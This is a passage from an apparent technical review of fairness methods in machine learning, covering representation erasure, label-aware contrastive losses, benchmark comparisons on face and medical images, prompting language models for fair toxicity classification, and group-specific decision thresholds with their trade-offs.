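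Partial hiding did best on the X-rays. Hiding sex at a medium trade-off setting reduced the equalised-odds gap to 2 points for fluid in the lungs and 1 point for an enlarged heart, compared with about 5 at the strongest setting. Attackers recovered sex almost equally well at both settings, so measuring leakage would not have shown which model was fairer. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods did not completely remove information about the group, and that weakening an unnecessarily strong signal can act as a regulariser.

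Another X-ray study fits this account. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), LEACE cut the gap in missed diagnoses between patients under 40 and a reference group from 16.7 points to 5.4 with one encoder, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another. With the second encoder, a nonlinear attacker still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.994, so the erasure was far from complete. For patients aged 80 and over, the gap with the first encoder reversed, from 2.7 points in one direction to 3.5 in the other.

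Hiding the group can also fail when the proportions in the data change. The classifier described in the discussion of accuracy limits achieves perfect parity on the skewed tweets by misreading 30 in every 100 tweets of each dialect. On the balanced test set, it would label 31 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 69 per cent of those in Standard American English as happy. Someone guessing the dialect from its predictions would then be right 69 per cent of the time. Parikh and colleagues prove that if predictions are independent of the group within each label, they remain so after such a change, provided that the people with a given label and group stay the same.

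### When the leak is itself the harm

Low leakage is valuable in itself in face recognition, because the systems store a feature vector for every enrolled person, and anyone who obtains these vectors can try to infer gender or ethnic origin from them. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured leakage by the strongest of four kinds of attacker. With gender leakage of at most 52.5 per cent, its method still matched 82.4 per cent of image pairs of the same person, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best earlier method. The method protects only people whose gender the attacker does not already know, because an attacker who has a labelled vector of the same person can match the two. Its effect on fairness was mixed, because false matches became more evenly spread across groups but the system more often failed to recognise people.

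When medical data is shared, the relevant leak is whatever the features reveal beyond the permitted task. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that releases X-ray features for detecting a collapsed lung but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which is evidence of past treatment. After LEACE, an attacker detected the tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. The diagnosis alone would allow an AUROC of 0.886, so a standard audit would find no extra leak. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker given that diagnosis still reached 0.771.

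LEACE also made the features much less useful for detecting collapsed lungs, the permitted task. A linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Erasing the tube information separately within each diagnosis kept the AUROC at 0.865 and left about the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767).

Hiding a group does not necessarily protect individual patients' privacy either. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, LEACE did not reduce the success of attacks that infer whether a particular patient's images were in the training data.

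## Contrastive losses that take the label into account

Parikh and colleagues found that hiding a person's group within each class usually narrows the gaps in error rates, but hiding it across the whole dataset often widens them. Contrastive training can hide the group in either way, depending on which pairs of examples its loss pushes apart. Two papers from 2022 propose losses that depend on the class label as well as the group, one for text and one for photographs of faces.

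### Two targets that conflict

The joint contrastive loss by Shen and colleagues pushes apart the representations of people in the same group, whatever their class. In *An Attention-Based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning*, Nielsen and Nguyen (2024) start from Fair-InfoNCE, another loss that ignores the label. It is low when the encoder can pick out an altered copy of each example from among other examples in the same group. Information about the group does not help with this matching because all the candidates belong to the same group.

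On the biographies, a contrastive loss that ignores the profession label trains the model to remove all information about gender, including the part correlated with profession, as a discriminator without the label does. It therefore aims at demographic parity. A loss that compares men and women only within a profession does not penalise the correlation between gender and profession, so it aims at equalised odds.

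He and colleagues prove that a linear method cannot reach both targets and stay useful when group and label are associated. Suppose male and female nurses have the same average vector $m_N$, and male and female surgeons have the same average vector $m_S$. In the sample used for telling nurses from surgeons, about 90 per cent of the women and 13 per cent of the men are nurses, so the average for all women differs from the average for all men by $0.77\,(m_N-m_S)$. Removing this difference too would require $m_N = m_S$, and no linear classifier could then have a lower loss than a constant prediction of the profession.

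### Splitting the group information into two terms

Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, derive a loss from the definition of equalised odds. Let $Z$ be a text's representation, $A$ the protected attribute and $Y$ the label. Equalised odds holds if $I(Z;A\mid Y)$, the information that the representation gives about the group beyond what the label gives, is zero. This quantity is hard to compute directly, so they use a second representation $Z'$, which the encoder produces from an altered copy of the same text. They show that

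$$I(Z;A\mid Y)\approx I(Z';Z\mid Y)-I(Z';Z\mid A,Y)$$

An example with four nurses, two women and two men, shows why. If all four have different representations, identifying one representation takes two bits, or one bit if the gender is already known. The one-bit difference is the information needed to tell the genders apart. If there are only two representations, each shared by a woman and a man, identifying one takes one bit whether or not the gender is known. The difference is then zero, so the representation contains no information about gender.

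The approximation assumes that the altered copy and the label together almost determine the original's representation, that is, $H(Z\mid Z',Y)\le\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$. The two sides of the equation then differ by at most $\epsilon$. The proof also relies on conditional entropies never being negative, which is true for features with finitely many values but not for continuous ones. The result is therefore better read as a motivation for the loss than as a guarantee about a trained network.

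Fairness requires a small $I(Z';Z\mid Y)$ and a large $I(Z';Z\mid A,Y)$, and Chi and colleagues use one loss for each. To reduce $I(Z';Z\mid Y)$, they derive an upper bound that is low when any two texts with the same label have similar representations. In practice they replace the bound with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}$, which also pushes different classes apart. To raise $I(Z';Z\mid A,Y)$, they use a lower bound, which gives a conditional contrastive loss:

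$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{N_i-1}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in S(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i'$ is the representation of the altered copy. The set $S(i)$ contains all other texts in the batch with the same label and group as text $i$, copies included, and $N_i$ is the number of texts with that label and group, including text $i$. For a female nurse, the loss is low if her biography is close to its own copy and far from the biographies of other female nurses.

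$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}$ draws all nurses together, while $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$ spreads out the female nurses and, separately, the male nurses. The nurses can then form one mixed-gender cluster, but not two tight single-gender clusters. In plots of the biographies, Chi and colleagues found small single-gender clusters within professions after ordinary training and after training with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}$ alone. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$ mixed the genders more.

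Very small groups benefit little from $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$. If a batch contains only one text about a female rapper, the only other text with the same label and group is its altered copy. The fraction then equals 1 whatever the encoder does, and the loss for that text is zero. Chi and colleagues tried batch sizes up to 256, and fewer than one in 200 batches of that size would contain texts about two female rappers.

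### One stage or two

The one-stage version trains the encoder and classifier together:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy, $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two task losses and $\lambda$ is the trade-off setting. The two-stage version first trains the encoder on $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$, then freezes it and trains a classifier with cross-entropy.

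This version should avoid the large drop in accuracy that Shen and colleagues had with two-stage training on the biographies, where the denominators of the two contrastive losses cancelled. In the loss by Chi and colleagues, the denominators differ because the one in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$ covers only a single profession and gender, so the part of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}$ that separates professions remains.

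### Toxic comments and biographies

Chi and colleagues tested both versions on the biographies and on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. They used the 42,906 Jigsaw comments labelled for race or ethnicity, about 28 per cent of which are toxic. The protected attribute is whether a comment mentions Black people, which 38 per cent of them do, so it describes the comment's content and not its author.

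Most of the earlier experiments on biographies kept BERT frozen. Chi and colleagues updated BERT during debiasing for every method except INLP, which they applied to a BERT encoder they had already fine-tuned on the task. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of comments flagged as toxic that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model finds. With two groups, their equalised-odds gap is the TPR gap plus the gap in false positive rates. On the biographies they sum this gap over all 28 professions, so the figures are not comparable with GAP.

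They adapted the baselines to the same goal. The discriminators in both adversarial methods, a single one and a diverse ensemble of three, took the label into account, and INLP trained each of its classifiers on a single class. The results, over five random seeds, were:

| Method | Toxic comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, two-stage | Highest F1 of all; smaller and steadier gap than INLP at an F1 of about 0.58 | Trade-off similar to INLP's, with less variation between runs |
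| INLP | Better than two-stage training at an F1 of 0.62 to 0.64 | Among the two best |
| Contrastive, one-stage | Gap changes less with $\lambda$ than in two-stage training | Same pattern |
| Adversarial, one or three discriminators | Worse than the contrastive methods and INLP, and less stable | Same, by a larger margin |

Raising $\lambda$ generally narrowed the gap but lowered F1, so the loss does not avoid the trade-off. Two-stage training and INLP are the two best methods, and on the comments, which one is better depends on the level of F1.

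The adversarial methods may have done badly because of how they were tuned. For the contrastive methods, Chi and colleagues searched four temperatures, four batch sizes and four ways of altering a text, such as translating it into another language and back. On the biographies, they tried only four adversarial weights, from 0.1 to 1, whereas Han and colleagues had searched from 0.001 to 1,000. In the fairlib benchmark, which tuned all methods with the same kind of search, adversarial methods did better than INLP on the biographies.

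INLP's results depended heavily on the encoder it started from. It worked well on the version of BERT saved when the validation loss was lowest, but had almost no effect on the version from the last epoch of the same run. On the original BERT, without fine-tuning, performance fell sharply with more rounds. This dependence may explain some of the disagreement between earlier papers about INLP, including Iskander and colleagues' finding that it changed almost nothing after they fine-tuned BERT on the professions.

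Two-stage training was less sensitive. On the biographies, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 shrank the gap at every temperature and batch size tested, and with every way of altering the text. But conditioning on the label is evidently not enough by itself to improve fairness. In the 2022 follow-up by Shen and colleagues, a different loss that compares men and women within each profession left fairness on all 28 professions almost unchanged.

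### Why ordinary contrastive training can favour learning gender

*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of the ordinary supervised contrastive loss. The paper proves that on data where each class is correlated with one group to the same degree, this loss falls when the representation contains more information about the group.

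Suppose a model predicts whether annotators called a face attractive, and that 80 per cent of the "attractive" class are women and 80 per cent of the other class are men. Adding a small feature with the value $b$ for women and $-b$ for men raises the similarity of two people of the same gender by $b^2$ and lowers that of two people of different genders by $b^2$. For a woman in the attractive class, the average similarity to her own class rises by $0.6b^2$ and the average similarity to the other class falls by $0.6b^2$, and both changes reduce the loss. The changes are reversed for men in the attractive class and women in the other class, but these groups make up only one in five people, so the total loss falls.

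Their remedy changes the negatives, the examples that the loss pushes away from the anchor. An anchor's negatives are now only those people who share its protected attribute and belong to a different class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fscl}}=\sum_i\left(\log\sum_{t\in T(i)}e^{s_{it}/\tau}-\frac{\bar s_i^{\,\mathrm{class}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $T(i)$ contains the new negatives, $s_{it}$ is the anchor's similarity to negative $t$, and $\bar s_i^{\,\mathrm{class}}$ is again its average similarity to the other members of its class, who are still its positives. The gender feature no longer lowers the loss. If the positive example has the anchor's gender, its similarity to the anchor and those of all the negatives rise by the same $b^2$, so the loss does not change. If the positive has the other gender, its similarity falls while those of the negatives rise, so the loss increases.

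The losses by Shen and colleagues and by Park and colleagues both equal 0.56 per anchor on the earlier batch of four tweets, at a temperature of 1. They differ when the classes and groups have unequal sizes. The loss by Shen and colleagues pushes a female nurse away from all women, including other female nurses, and only part of that push cancels, whereas the loss by Park and colleagues pushes her away only from women in other professions.

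Park and colleagues also found that large groups dominate the loss because they supply more anchors and more positives, so they added *group-wise normalisation*. It weights anchors so that every combination of class and group has the same total weight, and weights each anchor's positives so that every group has the same total weight. In the batch of biographies with 89 female and 9 male nurses, male nurses would then provide half of the pull on a female nurse instead of about a tenth. This would correct the imbalance that probably held back joint contrastive training on the biographies, although Park and colleagues tested their loss only on images.

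*FairContrast* (2025), a method for tabular data, also uses group-aware positives. It aims at equal opportunity by drawing together the representations of people from different groups who have the favourable outcome.

### Results on photographs of faces

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels. Park and colleagues chose labels that were strongly correlated with gender or age but left out the most extreme cases, such as heavy make-up, which only 22 men in the test set have. They trained the encoder first, then trained a classifier on its frozen features. Their equalised-odds gap is the average of the TPR gap and the gap in false positive rates, so lower is better.

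The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for three of the labels with gender as the protected attribute. Gradient reversal and LNL are adversarial methods. MFD trains a new model to imitate the group-averaged features of an existing one.

| Method | Attractive: accuracy | Gap | Big nose: accuracy | Gap | Bags under eyes: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.6 | 27.8 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
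| Gradient reversal | 77.2 | 24.9 | 82.5 | 14.0 | 81.9 | 6.7 |
| LNL | 79.9 | 21.8 | 82.3 | 10.7 | 81.6 | 5.0 |
| MFD | 78.0 | 7.4 | 78.0 | 7.3 | 79.0 | 8.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 80.5 | 30.5 | 84.6 | 20.7 | 84.3 | 20.8 |
| Fair contrastive | 79.1 | 11.5 | 82.1 | 7.0 | 82.7 | 3.8 |
| Fair contrastive, normalised | 79.1 | 6.5 | 82.9 | 4.7 | 83.4 | 3.0 |

The normalised loss cut the gap by roughly three quarters in each task and lowered accuracy by about one point or less. It had a smaller gap than both adversarial methods in every column and was more accurate than both, except on attractiveness, where LNL was 0.8 points more accurate. The gap fell less for attractiveness with age as the protected attribute, from 16.8 to 12.4.

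Ordinary supervised contrastive training produced a larger gap than the plain model in these three tasks, as expected from the argument about gender information. Across all nine combinations of labels and protected attributes, however, it was less fair in five and fairer in four.

Adding gradient reversal to ordinary contrastive training reduced the gap on attractiveness from 30.5 to 21.0, but it also reduced accuracy from 80.5 to 76.6 per cent. Adding it to the normalised fair loss slightly increased the gap, from 6.5 to 9.0. Changing the negatives therefore worked better here than adding an adversary, and combining the two brought no benefit.

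The loss can also work with few group labels. When only 5 per cent of the photographs had gender labels, the better of two ways of handling the unlabelled photographs gave a gap of 18.8 and an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. Ordinary contrastive training with gradient reversal did worse on both measures, even with all the labels.

Park and colleagues also tested a version that trains the encoder without class labels. On attractiveness, it had a gap of 14.8, more than twice that of the normalised loss, and an accuracy of 74.6 per cent. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that one part of this version aligns two views of the same image, and the other spreads out the representations of people who share a protected attribute. When class labels are used, the spreading applies only between people from different classes.

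Park and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender on UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 photographs, with ethnicity (Caucasian or not) as the protected attribute. They skewed the training set so that one ethnic group had two, three or four times as many men as women and the other had the opposite ratio, and they tested on a balanced set. Their loss gave the fairest results at every level of skew, and its advantage over the other methods grew with the skew. Its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary contrastive training. Results were similar with age as the protected attribute.

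### The 2026 vision benchmark

Most of this lead disappeared in a later comparison by other researchers. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned a plain model and 13 other methods separately on each of seven image datasets, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors. The methods include the fair contrastive loss, LAFTR (the adversarial method from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*) and OxonFair, which adjusts a model's decisions after training.

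To represent the plain model, Tan and colleagues chose the version whose accuracies for the two groups were closest to the best that any version reached for each group. For every other method, they chose the model with the smallest accuracy gap between groups among those at least as accurate as this baseline for both. If there was none, they accepted a model that was more accurate for the worse-off group but less accurate for the better-off one or, failing that, a model that was less accurate for both.

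The table shows accuracy and an equalised-odds score. Higher scores are better, unlike with Park's gap. For the two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, the accuracy columns give AUROC.

| Dataset (task; groups) | Plain: accuracy | Odds | LAFTR: accuracy | Odds | Fair contrastive: accuracy | Odds | OxonFair: accuracy | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair; gender) | 86.6 | 81.9 | 86.6 | 81.2 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 78.1 |
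| UTKFace (gender; race) | 92.8 | 97.6 | 93.2 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| FairFace (ethnicity; gender) | 66.8 | 96.2 | 66.4 | 94.7 | 65.4 | 97.1 | – | – |
| Facet (visible face; gender) | 67.6 | 96.5 | 70.7 | 96.4 | 67.8 | 96.5 | 68.1 | 83.4 |
| HAM10000 (malignancy; age) | 88.4 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| Fitz17k (malignancy; skin type) | 89.7 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 90.7 | 97.5 | 89.6 | 99.3 |
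| Waterbirds (species; background) | 85.6 | 66.5 | 85.7 | 68.2 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 95.0 |

The fair contrastive loss has a higher equalised-odds score than LAFTR on five datasets, the same score on UTKFace and a much lower one on HAM10000. Compared with the plain model, it raises the score by only 0.8 points on average across the six datasets with groups of people. The large gain is on Waterbirds, where the groups are land and water backgrounds behind birds. Tan and colleagues warn that correlations like those between birds and backgrounds may be easier to remove than differences between groups of people.

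On CelebA the loss narrowed the gap by 3.5 points, compared with 12 to 21 points for the three labels in the original table. The tasks differ (wavy hair instead of attractiveness, for example), so the two results do not directly contradict each other. The selection rule also favours models with high accuracy in both groups over those with the best equalised odds. Even so, GapReg, another method in the benchmark, which directly penalises the gap between groups, had an equalised-odds score of 93.9 on CelebA at the same accuracy of 85.6 per cent.

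The fair contrastive loss was better than the baseline for both groups on six of the seven datasets when measured on validation data, and on four when measured on test data. LAFTR was better for both groups on three datasets, and on three others it widened the gap at the worse-off group's expense. A method that randomly distorts training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, was better for both groups on all seven datasets, but it changed equalised odds very little except on Waterbirds.

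OxonFair's results vary the most. Its scores of 99.3 on the skin images may be misleading, because its demographic parity scores there are also above 99. A model that labelled almost every image benign would get similar scores, and AUROC would not reveal this because it does not depend on the decision threshold.

Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the fairness methods do not significantly outperform a carefully tuned plain model when accuracy is also considered. Their significance test ranks 13 methods on seven datasets, so it can detect only large differences. Two methods would have to differ by almost seven places in average rank to be significantly different at the 5 per cent level. The results are therefore compatible with a modest advantage for the fair contrastive loss, but not with the consistently large one reported in the original paper.

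Large models that answer questions about images also had accuracy gaps between groups. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the average gap was 2.9 points with 7 billion parameters, 7.7 with 32 billion and 3.4 with 72 billion.

### Generative models as text classifiers

A large generative model can classify comments without being trained for the task if its prompt describes the task. The simplest way to debias it is to add an instruction to be fair. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2 on Civil Comments, the source of the Jigsaw comments. The model wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims 89 per cent more often than harmless comments about Christians, and harmless comments about Jews 48 per cent more often. With fairness instructions, both rates were still about 40 per cent higher than the rate for Christians.

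The study suggests that this is because an instruction applies to one comment at a time, while equal error rates are a property of many decisions together. Two alternatives did better. The first adds a penalty during training when harmless comments about different groups receive different distributions of scores. Like the conditional contrastive losses, it compares only comments with the same label. The second trains a small second model to correct the scores afterwards. The penalty gave the better trade-off where both were possible, but it requires access to the model's internals.

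Instructions had more effect on a newer model. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned BERT with Qwen3-4B, a generative model with 4 billion parameters, on comments from the same collection. They added up the absolute differences between each group's error rate and the average across groups. For race, which has two groups, this sum equals the gap between their error rates. For religion, it covers Christians, Muslims and Jews.

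| Model | Race: accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Religion: accuracy | False positive sum | False negative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.4 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 85.9 | 5.8 | 30.9 |
| BERT, counterfactual data | 76.8 | 5.9 | 18.5 | 84.8 | 5.7 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 77.5 | 21.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fairness instruction | 70.4 | 4.3 | 11.1 | 80.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

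The instruction narrowed every gap in the table and slightly raised accuracy, but it widened some gaps that are not in the table. For religion, the differences in accuracy between groups grew from 17.4 to 19.3, and for gender the gap in false negatives rose from 3.7 to 5.2. Even with the instruction, Qwen3-4B was five to eight points less accurate on all three attributes than BERT, a small model trained for the task.

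Retraining gave no more consistent results. The "counterfactual data" row comes from adding copies of the training comments in which one group's name replaces another's. For race, this reduced the average change in BERT's predicted probability after such a swap from 3.2 points to 0.5, but both gaps in error rates widened. Wang and colleagues got better results with a different form of retraining. They estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction and penalised the model for relying on words that name a group. This substantially reduced the differences in false negative rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy.

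Prompts may reduce a model's bias without changing its direction. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) examined which occupations Llama 3 8B associates with men and which with women. Prompting the model to reason step by step made it fairer overall, but its biases still correlated at 0.97 or above with those of the underlying model. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found a related pattern by putting different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation. Llama 3.1 8B recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones.

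Choosing among language models by their gap alone is as risky as choosing among smaller classifiers that way. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* includes results for 56 older language models on 2,000 comments that mention Black or white people, 29.4 per cent of them toxic. One model had a demographic parity gap of only 1.0 points, but its accuracy was 29.7 per cent, about what a model would get by labelling every comment toxic.

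Newer methods try to avoid both retraining the model and giving it a permanent instruction. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the neurons just before the model's output layer that contribute most to stereotyped answers, and fix their values at a constant. *When to Invoke* (2026) inserts the names of different groups into the same sentence and measures how much the predicted probability of hate speech changes. It adds a fairness prompt only if the change is large.

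Measuring the change in this way is more reliable than prompting the model to judge whether its answer was biased. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B check 4,000 of its own predictions for bias, and it labeled 86 as biased. Those 86 changed less than the others when the researchers swapped the group mentioned in the comment.

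## Adjusting thresholds after training, and results on tabular records

Projection changes a trained model's features and fits a new final layer, while the other main kind of post-processing changes only the decisions. A classifier with two classes usually produces a score, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will repay, and accepts everyone above a threshold. A single threshold can produce very different error rates in two groups, but setting a separate threshold for each group can make those rates equal.

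In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) worked out how to choose these thresholds and introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds as measures of fairness. Much of the evidence on the method comes from tabular records, such as census or credit data, where each row describes a person and each column a feature.

### Separate thresholds for two groups

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into four bands by credit score. In each of two groups, 100 applicants would repay a loan and 100 would default:

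| Score band | A: repay | A: default | B: repay | B: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 70 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| High | 20 | 10 | 36 | 18 |
| Medium | 7 | 30 | 14 | 18 |
| Low | 3 | 50 | 10 | 54 |

Lending to the top two bands gives the highest accuracy in both groups. But 90 per cent of the people in group A who would repay then get a loan, compared with 76 per cent of those in group B. Equal opportunity requires these rates to be the same. The lender can equalise them by also lending to the medium band in group B, which raises that group's rate to 90 per cent.

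Equalised odds also requires the same share of defaulters in each group to get loans. Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and the curve through all these pairs is the group's *ROC curve*. Group A's thresholds give the pairs (10, 70), (20, 90) and (50, 97), and group B's give (10, 40), (28, 76) and (46, 90). No pair occurs in both lists, so thresholds alone cannot equalise the odds unless the lender accepts everyone or no one.

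Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising. If the lender chooses at random between two thresholds for each applicant, the group's pair of rates lies on the straight line between the pairs those thresholds produce. The lender can move group A to group B's pair (28, 76) by accepting everyone in the very high band and one in five of the others at random. Loans then go to 70 + 30/5 = 76 of the people who would repay and 10 + 90/5 = 28 of those who would default.

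| Rule | A: repayers accepted | A: defaulters accepted | B: repayers accepted | B: defaulters accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 90 | 20 | 76 | 28 | 79.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 90 | 20 | 90 | 46 | 78.5% |
| Equalised odds | 76 | 28 | 76 | 28 | 74.0% |

The lender cannot raise group B to group A's rates, because the score predicts repayment less well in group B. Hardt and colleagues write that equalised odds means classifying everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". Equal opportunity is less demanding, and with a continuous score it needs no randomisation, because the lender can set each group's threshold to give exactly the same true positive rate.

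### What equal error rates cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues applied these rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that lending was profitable only if the borrower's chance of repayment was above 82 per cent, and compared each rule's profit with that of the most profitable set of thresholds. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent, equalised odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent.

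Under the single threshold, Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores were less accurate for the minority groups, and the lender could no longer benefit from the better predictions for white borrowers. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the lender bears this cost, because the lender can reduce it by collecting better data on the groups it predicts badly.

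They also prove that thresholding is close to the best possible method if the original score is good enough. Let $R^*$ be the ideal score, the true probability of the outcome given all the features and the group, and let $\hat R$ be the model's score. The best equalised-odds classifier that uses only $\hat R$ and the group then satisfies

$$\text{its expected loss}\;\le\;\text{lowest possible loss under equalised odds}+2\sqrt2\,d(\hat R,R^*)$$

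Here $d$ is the largest difference between the two scores in the share of people above a threshold, across all thresholds, groups and true labels. If $d$ is one percentage point, the error rate after thresholding is at most 2.8 points above the lowest possible.

The guarantee is weak when the score is far from ideal. Suppose a model trained on the skewed dialect tweets can use only one feature. Dialect predicts sentiment correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the presence of a certain word predicts it correctly 75 per cent of the time in every combination of dialect and sentiment. The most accurate model therefore uses dialect. It gives all tweets in one dialect the same score, so no thresholds can separate the happy ones from the sad ones, and enforcing equalised odds reduces the model to guessing, with 50 per cent accuracy. A model that used the word instead would satisfy equalised odds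 with 75 per cent accuracy. Training with a fairness constraint could find that model, but adjusting thresholds afterwards could not.

### Comparing models after undoing the constraint

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran a large experiment to test whether such cases matter in practice. They argue that earlier comparisons treated thresholding unfairly, because researchers usually made it equalise the error rates exactly while the competing methods left some gap.

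In the lending example, exact equality lowers accuracy to 74.0 per cent. If the lender tolerates gaps of up to 10 points, it can keep group B's original threshold and accept four in five applicants in group A's high band instead of all of them. Accuracy is then 79.0 per cent. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

Earlier comparisons also mixed up the effect of the fairness method with the quality of the underlying model. To separate them, Cruz and Hardt use *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses new thresholds for its scores to maximise accuracy alone. Suppose a competing lender's fair model has an accuracy of 76 per cent and gaps of 5 points, while the ordinary model above has 79.5 per cent and a gap of 14. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 78 per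 cent, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model should then be more accurate when its thresholds also allow gaps of 5 points. Choosing at random between the 74.0 and 79.0 per cent rules already gives it 76.5 per cent accuracy with gaps of that size.

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from a United States census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, and one task from a survey of medical spending, with about 49,000 rows. Race was the protected attribute. They ran the census tasks once with four racial groups and once with two, which made 11 tasks on six datasets. For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods. Four methods were ordinary learners, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, and the other 16 combined a learner with one of five fairness methods that act before or during training.

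They unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds for every permitted gap, in one-point steps, and compared the results with all the other models on test data. In every task, the adjusted versions of this model matched or beat the rest at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

Although thresholding was the best last step in the five census tasks with four groups, fairness methods can still be useful during training. In three of those tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method combined with boosted trees. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method helped by producing more accurate scores, perhaps because it used more computation.

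Some of the tests were also easy, because with only two groups the most accurate model already had a gap of less than one point on two of the census tasks. On the medical survey, the margins of error were wide. More importantly for this comparison, the experiment did not include adversarial or contrastive training, or any text or images. Hardt also co-invented the thresholding method, so the test is not independent, although the code and the results for every model are public.

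### When the group is unknown

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. The decision-maker may not have this information, or the law may forbid using it. Adversarial and contrastive training have a practical advantage here because they need group labels only for the training data.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) replaces the group label with probabilities from a second model, which is trained to predict the group from the other features. In the lending example, an applicant with an estimated 90 per cent chance of belonging to group B would get most of that group's adjustment, even if the applicant was actually in group A. The correction can be only as precise as the estimate, and it would not work on features from which an erasure method had removed the group information.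 If the law forbids treating people differently by group, using an inferred group may not make the adjustment lawful.

Working without the group label also makes the calculation harder. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) describes one version of post-processing for when the group is known and another for when it is unknown. In both, a single number controls the strength of the correction. When the group is known, the measured unfairness typically falls steadily as this number rises, so the algorithm can find the right value quickly by repeatedly halving the search range. When the group is unknown, the unfairness may rise and fall, so the algorithm has to try a grid of values.

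The same paper notes that several earlier algorithms guarantee fairness only as the sample grows without limit. Thresholds based on few people can be far off. For example, a true positive rate of 70 per cent measured on the 34 or so female rappers in a test set of biographies has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Thresholds that equalised the measured rates could therefore leave a substantial gap between groups when applied to new people.

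### When equality only makes people worse off

Under equalised odds in the table of lending rules, fourteen people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans, eight who will default gain one, and nothing changes for group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call harming one group without helping another *levelling down*. They object to cases in which one group's loss does not cause the other's gain and only makes two numbers equal. In cancer screening, levelling down would mean missing more cancers in one group so that its detection rate matched another's.

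Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which sets a floor on each group's rate instead of requiring the rates to be equal. If the lender had to accept at least 90 per cent of the people who would repay in each group, it would lower group B's threshold and leave group A's alone, as in the equal-opportunity row of the table. With a floor of 76 per cent, it could keep the original threshold for both groups. Neither floor would lead to the result in the equalised-odds row.

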